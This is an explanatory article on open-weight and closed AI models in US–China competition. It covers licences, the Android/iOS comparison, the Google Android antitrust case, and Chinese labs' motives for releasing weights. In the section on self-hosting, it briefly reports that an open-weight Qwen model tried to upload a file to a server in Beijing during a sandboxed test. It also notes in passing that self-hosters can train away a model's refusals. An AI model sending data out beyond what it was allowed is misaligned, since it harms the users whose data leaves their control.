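# Open-weight and closed AI models in US–China competition, and the comparison with Android and iOS

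## What open-weight and closed models are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output, anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through a service. Chinese laboratories now publish most of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed. Commentators often compare open-weight models to Android, the phone software that Google lets other manufacturers install and alter, and closed models to iOS, which Apple puts only on its own phones.

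### What a download contains

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. The software turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, in which the weights are the multipliers. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights start as random numbers, and software sets them automatically during training. It runs the model on real text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a working model.

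Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the usual word for weights), according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which works out at about four and a half bits per weight. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that for each token the software uses only 16 of 896 blocks of weights, and about 104 billion parameters in all, under 4 per cent of the total. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different blocks and the machine has to keep all of them in memory.

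Labs release the weights with a licence, small files that describe the model's structure and, usually, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. In point.free's *Open weights are not open source*, a developer who works with released models complains that labs rarely publish the training data, the code that processed it or the training code. Moonshot released more than most labs. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the company published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure with K3's weights, though the Chinese state news agency does not list training data among them.

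Know-how is even harder to publish. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma count the people who build a system as a separate component, alongside chips, data, code and weights. Someone with only the weights can use and modify the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on. The developer also gives up some control, because copies of the weights spread and no one can recall them, a point Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*.

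### Degrees of openness

Between a closed model and a fully open one there are several stops, and people use the word "open" for most of them. At the closed end a customer gets a website or an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model hosted by someone else. For everything beyond that, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) agreed on four labels in Paris in May:

- *Weights Available AI*: free weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use, for instance by country or type of business. Kimi K3 belongs here, since large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot.
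- *Open Weights AI*: the same files under a standard open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass them on.
- *Open Source AI*: the training code as well, and the training data wherever the developer can legally and technically share it. A detailed description stands in for the rest.
- *Open Source AI with Open Data*: everything, including the full training data.

Everyday usage is looser than this. Most people call a model open-weight if they can download and modify it, whatever the licence.

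"Open source" is the more contested term. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has approved software licences since 1998, published a definition for AI in 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

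Most models that companies advertise as open source fail the definition's requirements on materials, and many also fail on the licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The Initiative does not regard these results as certifications. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the analyst firm RedMonk applied the ministers' labels to 68 models in 2026 and found 28 closed, 20 in the first category, 20 in the second and none in the two open-source categories. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they do not compete with the leading models, so its finding of no open-source models applies only to the strong end of the market.

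Some critics think even this definition is too lenient. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that letting developers withhold training data makes no sense, because the data is how a model gets programmed, and that "open weights" would be the honest name for partial releases. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and that a strict rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing data. Both sides have a point, but about different uses. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, requires only the weights, so a company can build a product on a model whose origins it knows little about, but an auditor looking for bias or stolen text needs the original training data.

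### One request, by different routes

Suppose an insurer wants a model to summarise a claim file of 10,000 tokens in 1,000 tokens.

If the model is closed, the insurer's program sends the file over the internet to the data centre of the developer or of a cloud company that hosts the model under contract. The terms of service determine how long that company may keep the file and whether it may train on it. The developer or cloud company pays for the chips and recovers the cost by charging per token. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, gives that model's price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so the job would cost about two cents. The insurer receives the summary but never has access to the weights. Some developers will fine-tune a closed model for a customer, but they keep the resulting weights. Developers can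 also change or retire a closed model, and the insurer then has to adjust.

Self-hosting takes work upfront. The insurer's engineers download the files once and load the weights into the memory of their own chips. A model of K3's size needs powerful hardware. The copy of the model card on Dell's page lists only one compatible Dell machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. The insurer pays for the hardware, electricity and staff however many claims it processes, but pays nothing per token. The claim file stays on its internal network. Anyone with the computers can run K3 "without interacting with its maker", according to the newsletter Interconnected. The engineers can fine-tune the model, keep the same version for years or train away its refusals. If it has a fault, they must fix it themselves or wait for a new release.

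Self-hosting a model does not guarantee that data stays on the user's servers. Model weights cannot send data by themselves, but many firms connect a model to other software and let it take actions, which can include sending data. Stan reports that in October 2026 the AI company Cohere said Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

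A customer can also pay another company to run an open-weight model. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven companies selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The customer sends the file to the host, which pays for the chips and controls the copy it runs, and Moonshot need not see the request. If the insurer uses Moonshot's own API instead, Moonshot gets the file. The insurer is then in much the same position as with a closed model, except that it can switch to another host and keep using the same model.

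### Who publishes weights and who does not

Before 2025 the best-known publisher of open weights was the American company Meta, with its Llama models. Attention moved to China on 20 January 2025, when the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use. Özcan and colleagues describe R1 as comparable to a closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time. RedMonk judges that DeepSeek has since shared more of its methods than most labs, including some of its training code but not the whole pipeline. By April 2026 the top three open-weight models ranked in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) all came from Chinese companies: Moonshot, the phone maker Xiaomi, and DeepSeek.

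Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026, at first only as a service. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, ranked it third on its index of nine evaluations, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 18 July the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated it as the world's largest "open-source" model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), although nobody outside Moonshot could download it until 27 July. By then it had slipped to fourth, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" in its own materials.

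On the third date, 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo under its own licence. Customers can rent the model on Amazon's cloud or download it and run it themselves (Amazon, 2026). It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model that Amazon has developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). In Amazon's comparison, Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests, but Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on eight of the nine public benchmarks in the full table.

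In early December 2026 the main developers line up roughly as follows.

| Practice | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights of a leading model | Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Xiaomi (MiMo) | Amazon (Ergo), Nvidia (Nemotron), Thinking Machines (Inkling) | Mistral (Large 4) |
| Publishes some weights, keeps its strongest model closed | Alibaba (Qwen) | OpenAI (gpt-oss open, GPT-6 closed), Google (Gemma open, Gemini closed), Meta (Muse Spark Open) | – |
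| Publishes no weights of its main models | – | Anthropic (Claude) | – |

The division between the countries is a tendency with many exceptions. The American company OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, some months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company might be "on the wrong side of history" about openness, as Nobel and colleagues recount. Elon Musk's xAI had published its Grok-1 model in March 2024. American non-profits made OLMo and Pythia, the best-known models that come with data and code. Europe's Mistral has not taken the same approach with every model either, and sold its 2025 Medium 3 model without publishing the weights.

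The large exception in China is Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely adapted in the world. It launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 as a service only, and had not published the weights by early December. Alibaba promised weights for smaller Qwen4 models but did not mention any for Max, according to the Korean developers' forum post PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). It had also kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max closed. Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, was the first Max model whose weights it released, and the download lacked the image input of the version on Alibaba's cloud. Stan presents the closed launch of Qwen4-Max as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but among recent ones it is a break only with Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba usually publishes its smaller models and sells access to its largest, which is closer to Google's practice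 than to Moonshot's.

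## How Android and iOS competed, and the comparison with AI

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, explained the company's free releases at a developer conference in Hangzhou in September 2025, saying that Alibaba had chosen openness to make Qwen the "Android" of the AI era, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Wu uses the comparison to describe a way to make money, while others use it to predict how the market will end up or which country will gain influence.

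### Who makes the comparison

An operating system is the software that manages a device's hardware and lets apps use it. Wu thinks that large models will take over this role. He expects people to say what they want in ordinary language, and most of today's apps to be replaced by agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The models and agents would run on a network of data centres that Wu calls the Super AI Cloud. Alibaba gives away its models, the equivalent of the operating system, and sells computing time on its cloud. Wu expects that there will eventually be only five or six clouds of the necessary size worldwide. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years.

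Alibaba applied the strategy to only some of its models from the start. Qwen3-Max, which it released on the day of Wu's speech, was closed. Not all Chinese companies want to follow Android's approach. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) describes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as following an "iOS-style path", because it ties its models to its own apps and prefers to perfect a closed version before it releases anything.

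Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, used the comparison in a July 2026 forecast, as Ma reports in *The war between competing AI models* (2026). Cox first discussed the contest between VHS and Betamax videocassettes. Many people thought Betamax was the better technology, but JVC licensed VHS to other manufacturers and VHS drove Betamax out. Open models could win in the same way, by being cheap, good enough and available everywhere. But Cox thinks it more likely that both kinds will survive, as they have in phones, where Apple's controlled premium system exists alongside Android, which is larger and more customisable. Open models would then hold down the price of closed ones, while closed models would set the standard for quality and safety. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also said that month that the world needs both, though Nvidia sells chips to developers of both.

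In the newsletter Interconnects (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert likens paying for the best model to buying an iPhone. A buyer could save money by choosing an Android phone and putting up with many small annoyances, "but why would you?" Lambert thinks the case for paying is even stronger at work, where a better model lets people get more done. The comparison is part of a longer argument that a few closed labs will keep high margins while many more companies share the income from open models.

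The comparison was already in use in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and was then mostly about countries. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* compared a language model to iOS or Android because developers build applications on top of it. The magazine argued that if American labs kept their best models closed, China would gain influence in countries that wanted strong AI at a low price. The Washington think tank Third Way compared an American model, Meta's Llama, to Android. Its *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025) argued that almost every smartphone in the world uses an American-made operating system largely because Google let other manufacturers use Android. It said open American models could spread in the same way, but warned against assuming that they would. Eight months later, a Chinese company claimed Android's role.

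### What Google gave away and what it kept

Google bought Android's original developer in 2005. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and Android reached the market in 2008. To get Android onto phones, Google worked with the Open Handset Alliance, which included the device makers Motorola and Samsung and the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia. The manufacturers got a good operating system without writing one, and they could sell phones for less than Apple did. By 2018 about 80 per cent of smart mobile devices ran Android, both in Europe and worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018). The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion that year for the way it had used that position.

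Each time Google develops a new version of Android, it publishes the source code. Anyone can download and modify the code to make their own version, known as a fork. But the code covers only the basic features of an operating system, not Google's own apps and services, such as the Play Store, where most people get their other apps. A manufacturer that wanted to include these apps and services had to sign contracts with Google, and the European Commission objected to three of the conditions in those contracts.

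Google licensed the Play Store only to manufacturers that also pre-installed Google Search and its Chrome browser. Manufacturers told the European Commission that they could not do without the store. It accounted for more than 90 per cent of app downloads on Android devices, and users could not lawfully download it themselves.

Anyone could modify Android's code, but a manufacturer that wanted to pre-install Google's apps also had to promise not to sell any device running a fork that Google had not approved. If it sold even one, it could lose the Play Store on all its other devices. The Commission found evidence that Google's conduct had stopped a number of large manufacturers from selling devices that ran Fire OS, Amazon's fork.

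Finally, Google shared its advertising revenue with some large manufacturers and network operators if they pre-installed no competing search engine on any device in an agreed range. A competitor that wanted to be on just one of those devices would have had to compensate the manufacturer for the revenue it would lose on all of them.

The Commission's best evidence that pre-installation mattered is a comparison from 2016. Google handled more than 95 per cent of searches on Android devices, which came with Google Search, but less than 25 per cent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. Buyers chose their own phones, so those who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people did. But that preference would have to be very strong to explain a gap of more than 70 points, since Google had over 90 per cent of the search market in most European countries.

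Google appealed and lost on nearly everything. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision* (2022), the General Court annulled the finding on revenue sharing because the Commission had made mistakes in testing whether an equally efficient search engine could have competed, and had refused Google a hearing on that test. The General Court upheld the rest and set the fine at €4.125 billion. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's remaining appeal on 2 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

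The Commission stated that it did not question the open-source model or Android as such, and it left Google free to set reasonable technical requirements for devices that carry its apps. The case established that a company can publish its code and still dominate a market. Among manufacturers that needed to license an operating system, Google had more than 95 per cent of the market outside China, and the General Court agreed that the open licence did not do enough to offset this. The Commission gave Google 90 days in 2018 to end the practices, so the contracts are a better guide to how Android rose than to its present terms in Europe.

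### Huawei without Google

In May 2019 the American government added Huawei to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign businesses. Huawei was then the second-largest smartphone maker, after Samsung, as KQED noted. Google stopped all business with Huawei that involved transferring hardware, software or technical services, except what was publicly available under open-source licences, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Huawei could therefore keep using the public Android code, but it lost access to Google's updates, and its next phones would have no Play Store, Gmail or YouTube.

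The cut-off separated the open part of Android from the closed part, which was the part buyers abroad would miss. Fortune (2019) predicted that a Google-free Android would be "a very tough sell" to people used to finding Google's apps on a new phone. The loss mattered much less inside China, because Google does not run the Play Store there and Chinese phone makers already had their own stores.

Huawei launched HarmonyOS in August 2019 as an Android alternative for the Chinese market, according to Shen, in *Huawei's HarmonyOS maintains lead over Apple iOS in China*. The system at first relied on Android code. In October 2024, more than five years after the cut-off, Huawei switched to an architecture without any Android code in HarmonyOS 5, which has its own kernel (the core that manages the hardware) and its own programming language. In November 2026 the company announced that over 100 million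 phones, tablets and computers ran version 5 or later, and that the system had more than 460,000 apps and services and 12 million registered developers, as Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) reports.

DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices* (August 2026) reported that HarmonyOS phones could access about 400,000 apps, but that only a little over 100,000 of them, about a quarter, were native to the system.

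Huawei has also borrowed part of Google's approach by publishing the base layer of HarmonyOS as OpenHarmony. Outside developers have made more than 120 versions of it for industries such as power, water and manufacturing. A Chinese analyst quoted in *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) concludes that American pressure failed and pushed China to invest in its own technology. This is largely right within China, but Huawei has yet to replace what it lost abroad. Counterpoint puts HarmonyOS at 22 per cent of phone sales in China and 5 per cent worldwide.

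### Who has the users and who gets the money

The sales figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026), and cover July to September 2026.

| Share of smartphones sold | Android | iOS | HarmonyOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| United States | 46% | 54% | – |
| China | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| India | 92% | 8% | – |

The quarter was unusual because a shortage of memory chips had raised prices, especially for cheap phones, and total sales were 16 per cent lower than a year before. Most cheap phones run Android, so its share fell from 79 per cent to 74, while iOS had its best third quarter ever. Even so, manufacturers sold more than three Android phones for every iPhone. Apple has all of iOS's share to itself, while Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, vivo and many others split Android's.

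People spend more in Apple's App Store than in Google Play, even though Google Play has more downloads. In the third quarter of 2025, they spent $29.4 billion in the App Store and $13.8 billion in Google Play, according to Sensor Tower's *Q3 2025 Digital Market Index* (2025). Google Play had 28.5 billion downloads and the App Store had 9.1 billion, so spending per download was about 48 cents on Google Play and $3.23 on the App Store. Games alone brought in $52.5 billion on the App Store in 2025 and $30 billion on Google Play, which had more than five times as many game downloads, according to Mendes's *App Store gaming revenue hit $52.5B in 2025*. Combined spending across the two stores has hardly changed, from $43.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $43.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Global mobile IAP revenue reached $43.6bn, up 5.3% year-on-year*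 (2026).

Sales in one quarter are a poor guide to how many people use each system, because phones last for years. Web traffic is a better guide, and MobiLoud (2026) puts iOS at 31 per cent of mobile web use from January to September 2026. By that measure, iOS accounts for less than a third of phone use but about two-thirds of app spending.

These figures somewhat overstate Apple's lead. For Android, Sensor Tower counts only Google Play, which leaves out every other Android store, including all those in China. It also leaves out advertising, which is how Google makes most of its money. The data show that people on the closed system spend more on apps, but they aren't enough to determine whether Apple earns more from iOS than Google does from Android.

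### Why a company gives a product away

Two products are complements if more demand for one means more demand for the other. Phones and mobile search are an example, since people with a smartphone search the web more often. A company that earns its money from one can gain by making the other cheap or free.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google earns $30 in search advertising over the life of each Android phone and could charge manufacturers $10 per phone for the operating system. If it charges nothing and manufacturers sell 100 phones, Google earns $3,000. With the fee it earns $40 per phone, so it earns less by charging if sales drop below 75. If advertising brought in only $10 per phone, Google would earn more by charging as long as sales stayed above 50. Giving a product away therefore makes most sense for a company that earns a lot from a complementary product, as Google does from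 search advertising, and whose customers are sensitive to price.

Google also had a defensive reason. According to the Commission, the company saw early on how the move from desktop computers to phones would affect its search engine, and wanted to make sure people kept using it. If another company had controlled the software on most phones, it could have made a different search engine the default or charged Google to be the default.

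The same reasoning explains why Apple keeps iOS to itself. Apple sells phones, and iOS is one reason people pay more for an iPhone. If Samsung could install iOS, Apple would be helping a competitor sell the same thing for less. Google did not need to defeat Apple, because Google Search was also the default on iPhones. The Commission concluded that Google's core business would lose little if a user switched from Android to Apple. In Wu's plan for Alibaba, cloud computing has the role that search has for Google. More people using Qwen should mean more people renting computers to run it.

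A platform can also be open in some roles and closed in others. *Opening Platforms* (2009), by the economists Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne, distinguishes four roles that can be opened or closed: users, makers of complements such as apps, providers that supply the platform to users, and the sponsor that owns the technology and decides how it develops. Phone manufacturers are providers in this scheme. Google let almost anyone be an Android user, app maker or manufacturer but remained the only sponsor. Apple is the only sponsor of iOS and the only manufacturer of phones that run it, and it decides which apps may enter its store.

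Kevin Boudreau's *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010) estimates the effects of different kinds of openness, using data on 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. When the owner of an operating system gave outside hardware companies more access to it, the rate of new device releases rose up to fivefold. Some owners also gave up part of their control over the system itself. This led to more devices too, but the additional effect was only about a tenth as large. The data end before the iPhone and count new devices, not profits or users. Still, the findings fit what Google did with Android, because nearly all of the increase in new devices came from letting partners in, which an owner can do without giving up control.

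The other half of the explanation is the network effect, which occurs when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. On phones, this effect comes from apps. Developers write for the system with the most users, or the users who spend the most, and users choose the system that has the apps they want. A new system has few users, so developers write few apps for it, which makes it hard to attract more users. Huawei had the money and engineers to write an operating system, but it also had to persuade thousands of other companies to rewrite their apps for the new system.

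Network effects make it hard for new systems to enter the market, and existing customers stay mostly because switching is difficult and expensive. The Commission mentions that people who move from Android to Apple may lose their apps, data and contacts and have to learn a new system. Someone who has paid for apps on one system usually has to pay again on the other. On Android, this lock-in comes mostly from the apps, which most users get through a store that Google controls, and very little comes from the code that Google gives away.

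### Six claims in one comparison

People who say that open-weight and closed AI will turn out like Android and iOS may be making any of six claims, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, Chinese models could gain many users without giving their developers or the Chinese government much power over those users.

1. *Openness wins users and closedness wins profit.* On phones the first half is clear from sales. The second half rests mainly on app spending, which leaves out Google's advertising. The AI version would need open-weight models to do a large share of the work while closed labs collect most of the revenue.

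2. *Freedom to customise recruits partners.* Manufacturers took up Android because they could adapt it to their own phones and prices. For AI the partners would be the companies that host models, the businesses and governments that fine-tune them, and the makers of chips. Third Way and The Diplomat both depend on this claim, because a country gains influence only if others build on its models.

3. *Complements lock users in.* Apps did this for phones. A model would need something similar around it, such as agents, tools or stored data, that people would lose or have to rebuild if they changed to another model.

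4. *The giver keeps control points.* Google kept the Play Store, its own apps and the contracts that went with them, and Huawei found out what it meant to lose them. The equivalent question for AI is what Moonshot or Alibaba could withhold from a user who already has a copy of the weights.

5. *The quality difference is tolerable.* Most of the world's phone buyers choose Android, and for everyday purposes it does what they need. Cox's "good enough" depends on the same being true of AI. Lambert doubts that it is true for demanding work, where a slightly better model may save hours. The answer depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and on which tasks.

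6. *Both sides survive.* Android and iOS have coexisted since 2008, and HarmonyOS has since become a third system in China. Apple could pay for iOS by selling phones and Google could pay for Android through search, so neither had to drive out the other to stay in business. For AI, this claim requires that the companies releasing weights, as well as those selling access to closed models, have an income that can pay for the next model.

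## Why Chinese labs release their weights

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, used to think that open models were for companies that had fallen behind. In March 2024 he told an interviewer that closed models would end up better because they attract more talent and money, and that publishing a leading model "would very likely be irrational". In an August 2025 interview, after Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2, he called the decision a mixture of belief and market strategy. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) cite both interviews in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a survey of possible motives written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

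A lab that publishes its weights lets other companies sell the same model, so it must either have a reason to give up those sales or believe it would not have made them. The reasons differ from lab to lab, and some of the benefits of release go to the Chinese state or other Chinese companies.

### Scarce chips and wary customers

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Training uses a fixed number of chips for a few weeks or months, and a lab can gather these from Chinese-made chips, stockpiles and the grey market. Inference needs more chips as the number of users grows, and the controls make it hard for a Chinese lab to keep adding chips. Once the lab publishes its weights, companies elsewhere can serve customers on their own chips.

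Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for lack of computing power within four days of launching Kimi K3, a week before it published the weights, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. DeepSeek's prices suggest that it also runs short at busy times. In August it raised the peak price of V4 Pro from 3 to 9 yuan per million input tokens and from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens, with a half-price rate for quiet hours, according to 吕 (2026) in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*.

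Kotasthane and colleagues call the scarcity explanation a myth. They say that Alibaba, which has the most chips in China, publishes the most models, and that Meta published Llama without facing any export controls. They also point to idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia ran at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

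Idle machines in Inner Mongolia don't help Moonshot unless they can run a model as large as K3. Alibaba usually keeps its largest models closed, while Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have fewer chips, release the weights of their best models. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if chip scarcity influenced the decision. A better objection to the scarcity explanation is that a lab with too many customers can raise its prices instead, as DeepSeek did. Scarcity doesn't force a lab to publish its weights, but it means the lab loses little by letting others serve the customers it has to turn away.

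Some foreign businesses are also reluctant to send their files to a server in China, whatever the price. Luong suggests that political and security worries are one reason companies abroad build their applications on American models. If the weights are released, these businesses can run a Chinese model on their own machines.

Fear of losing access to American models may matter as much. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and Thomson Reuters began to build on Chinese open-weight models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in time, so it turned the models off for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. 王 thinks businesses want a model that no government or supplier can switch off. This explains why businesses want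 open weights better than it explains why labs release them, because a download by itself earns the lab nothing.

### What the labs gain

Alibaba publishes models to bring customers to its cloud, as Eddie Wu explained. Its cloud revenue rose 34 per cent year on year in the September 2025 quarter, and revenue from AI products more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who use Qwen, but the growth rate doesn't show how many customers came because of Qwen, and anyone who downloads Qwen can run it on Amazon's cloud instead. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai only develop models, and Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that such companies struggle to make money from open ones.

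Yang hopes that releasing the weights will bring Moonshot customers later. For example, a start-up could train a legal agent on K2 with its own tools and do very well in that one field. He doesn't think publishing the weights improves the base model.

Releasing weights can also build the reputation of labs without a cloud business. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned the company respect. Luong argues that popular downloads help new labs attract staff, investors and customers, citing MiniMax, a Shanghai lab that raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its shares doubled on the first day, but MiniMax also makes a popular video generator, so the share price is weak evidence of how much investors valued its open models.

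A lab gets this benefit only if people know whose model they are using. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Cursor's launch announcement for its Composer 2 model in March 2026 did not mention Kimi. According to 王, a developer found the name in the API logs within a day.

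Releasing weights may also make research cheaper. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) cites two estimates that about 80 per cent of the computing used to develop a leading model goes to experiments and other development work, and the rest to the final training run. Suppose a lab would spend $80 million on research and $20 million on the final run. If other labs' publications let it skip a quarter of that research, it saves $20 million, as much as the final run costs. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese lab 01.AI, compares the country's labs to a study group whose members all build on each other's releases. DeepSeek, for instance, made smaller versions of R1 by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output.

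But a lab can read its competitors' published work without publishing its own, and closed American labs read it too. Lambert thinks the American labs learn less from it because they are some months ahead. A lab could also share its methods in a technical report and keep the weights private. Lambert stresses that the developer of an open model still pays nearly all of its cost. Users of an open-weight model can't improve the original in the way that users of open-source software find and fix bugs for everyone.

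Finally, free models may hurt American competitors. If customers can get something nearly as good for much less, OpenAI and Anthropic have to lower their prices, which leaves them less to spend on their next models. But the lab that releases a free model pays for it, while all of OpenAI's competitors benefit, including the lab's Chinese rivals. Pressure on American prices is therefore a better reason for Beijing to welcome open models than for a lab like Moonshot to release one. 吕 reports that the average price of closed models has fallen, but attributes this mainly to a price war among OpenAI, Google and other large companies.

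### What the state wants

Chinese policy favoured openness before there were any large language models to release. The phrase "open source and openness", which Xi Jinping used in a speech in July 2026, goes back to the national AI plan of 2017, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Later plans are more specific:

- In the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, the government encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets.
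- In the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, the State Council set targets for the use of AI in research, industry, public services and government, and called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem".
- In the Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from 2025, China proposed open-source collaboration across borders, shared AI resources and lower barriers to using AI.
- In the draft of the current Five-Year Plan, the 15th, the government kept its support for open development. It also called for work on agents, robots and models that handle several kinds of data, and for practical uses that would help to improve the models.

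*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese policymakers connect openness with wider participation in AI, common technical standards and less dependence on foreign technology. These are national aims, and none of the language above requires a company to publish its weights, but state funding makes doing so easier to afford. Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provinces offer vouchers covering 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud costs of training.

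The companies seem to have chosen open models before the government supported them. Kotasthane and colleagues know of no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think officials embraced open models as a source of influence after seeing how the world reacted to R1. Webster says Beijing gets goodwill abroad, possible business for Chinese cloud providers, and a challenge to the high prices of American companies. Because the government could stop a release, he infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. That doesn't mean officials told the companies to release their models, and Alibaba and ByteDance have both kept important ones closed.

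### The Takshashila paper's five explanations

Kotasthane and colleagues group the motives under five headings, which mix the interests of companies with those of the state.

| Explanation | Whose interest | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs Chinese labs little | The labs' | A cheap model can still earn money |
| Release brings prestige | The state's and the founders' | Prestige does not pay for the next model |
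| Free models undercut American labs | Mostly the state's | One lab pays and all its rivals benefit |
| China can absorb the cost | The state's and investors' | It explains the means, not the motive |
| AI use creates demand for Chinese infrastructure | Cloud companies' and manufacturers' | Most labs sell neither cloud computing nor hardware |

Kotasthane and colleagues recognise that two of these explanations conflict, since release cannot be both cheap and so expensive that it needs state-backed capital. The main evidence that it is cheap is DeepSeek's statement that R1 cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia chips. That sum covers only the last stage, in which DeepSeek taught an existing model to reason. The paper's own estimate for training a leading open-weight model in 2026 is around $200 million.

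They argue that China's controls on moving money abroad keep household savings in state-owned banks, which gives the state cheap money to invest. Cheap money encouraged too many companies to enter the market, as it had in solar panels and electric cars. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 language models with the Chinese regulator, and competition had made prices collapse. The collapse is a plausible reason why a lab might see little to lose by publishing its weights, even without a government plan.

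The infrastructure explanation applies to more than Alibaba's cloud. More AI use means more demand for electricity and equipment, and China accounts for over 80 per cent of world production at every stage of solar panel manufacturing. But Moonshot earns nothing when a data centre in Africa buys Chinese panels, so this broader argument only makes sense for the country as a whole.

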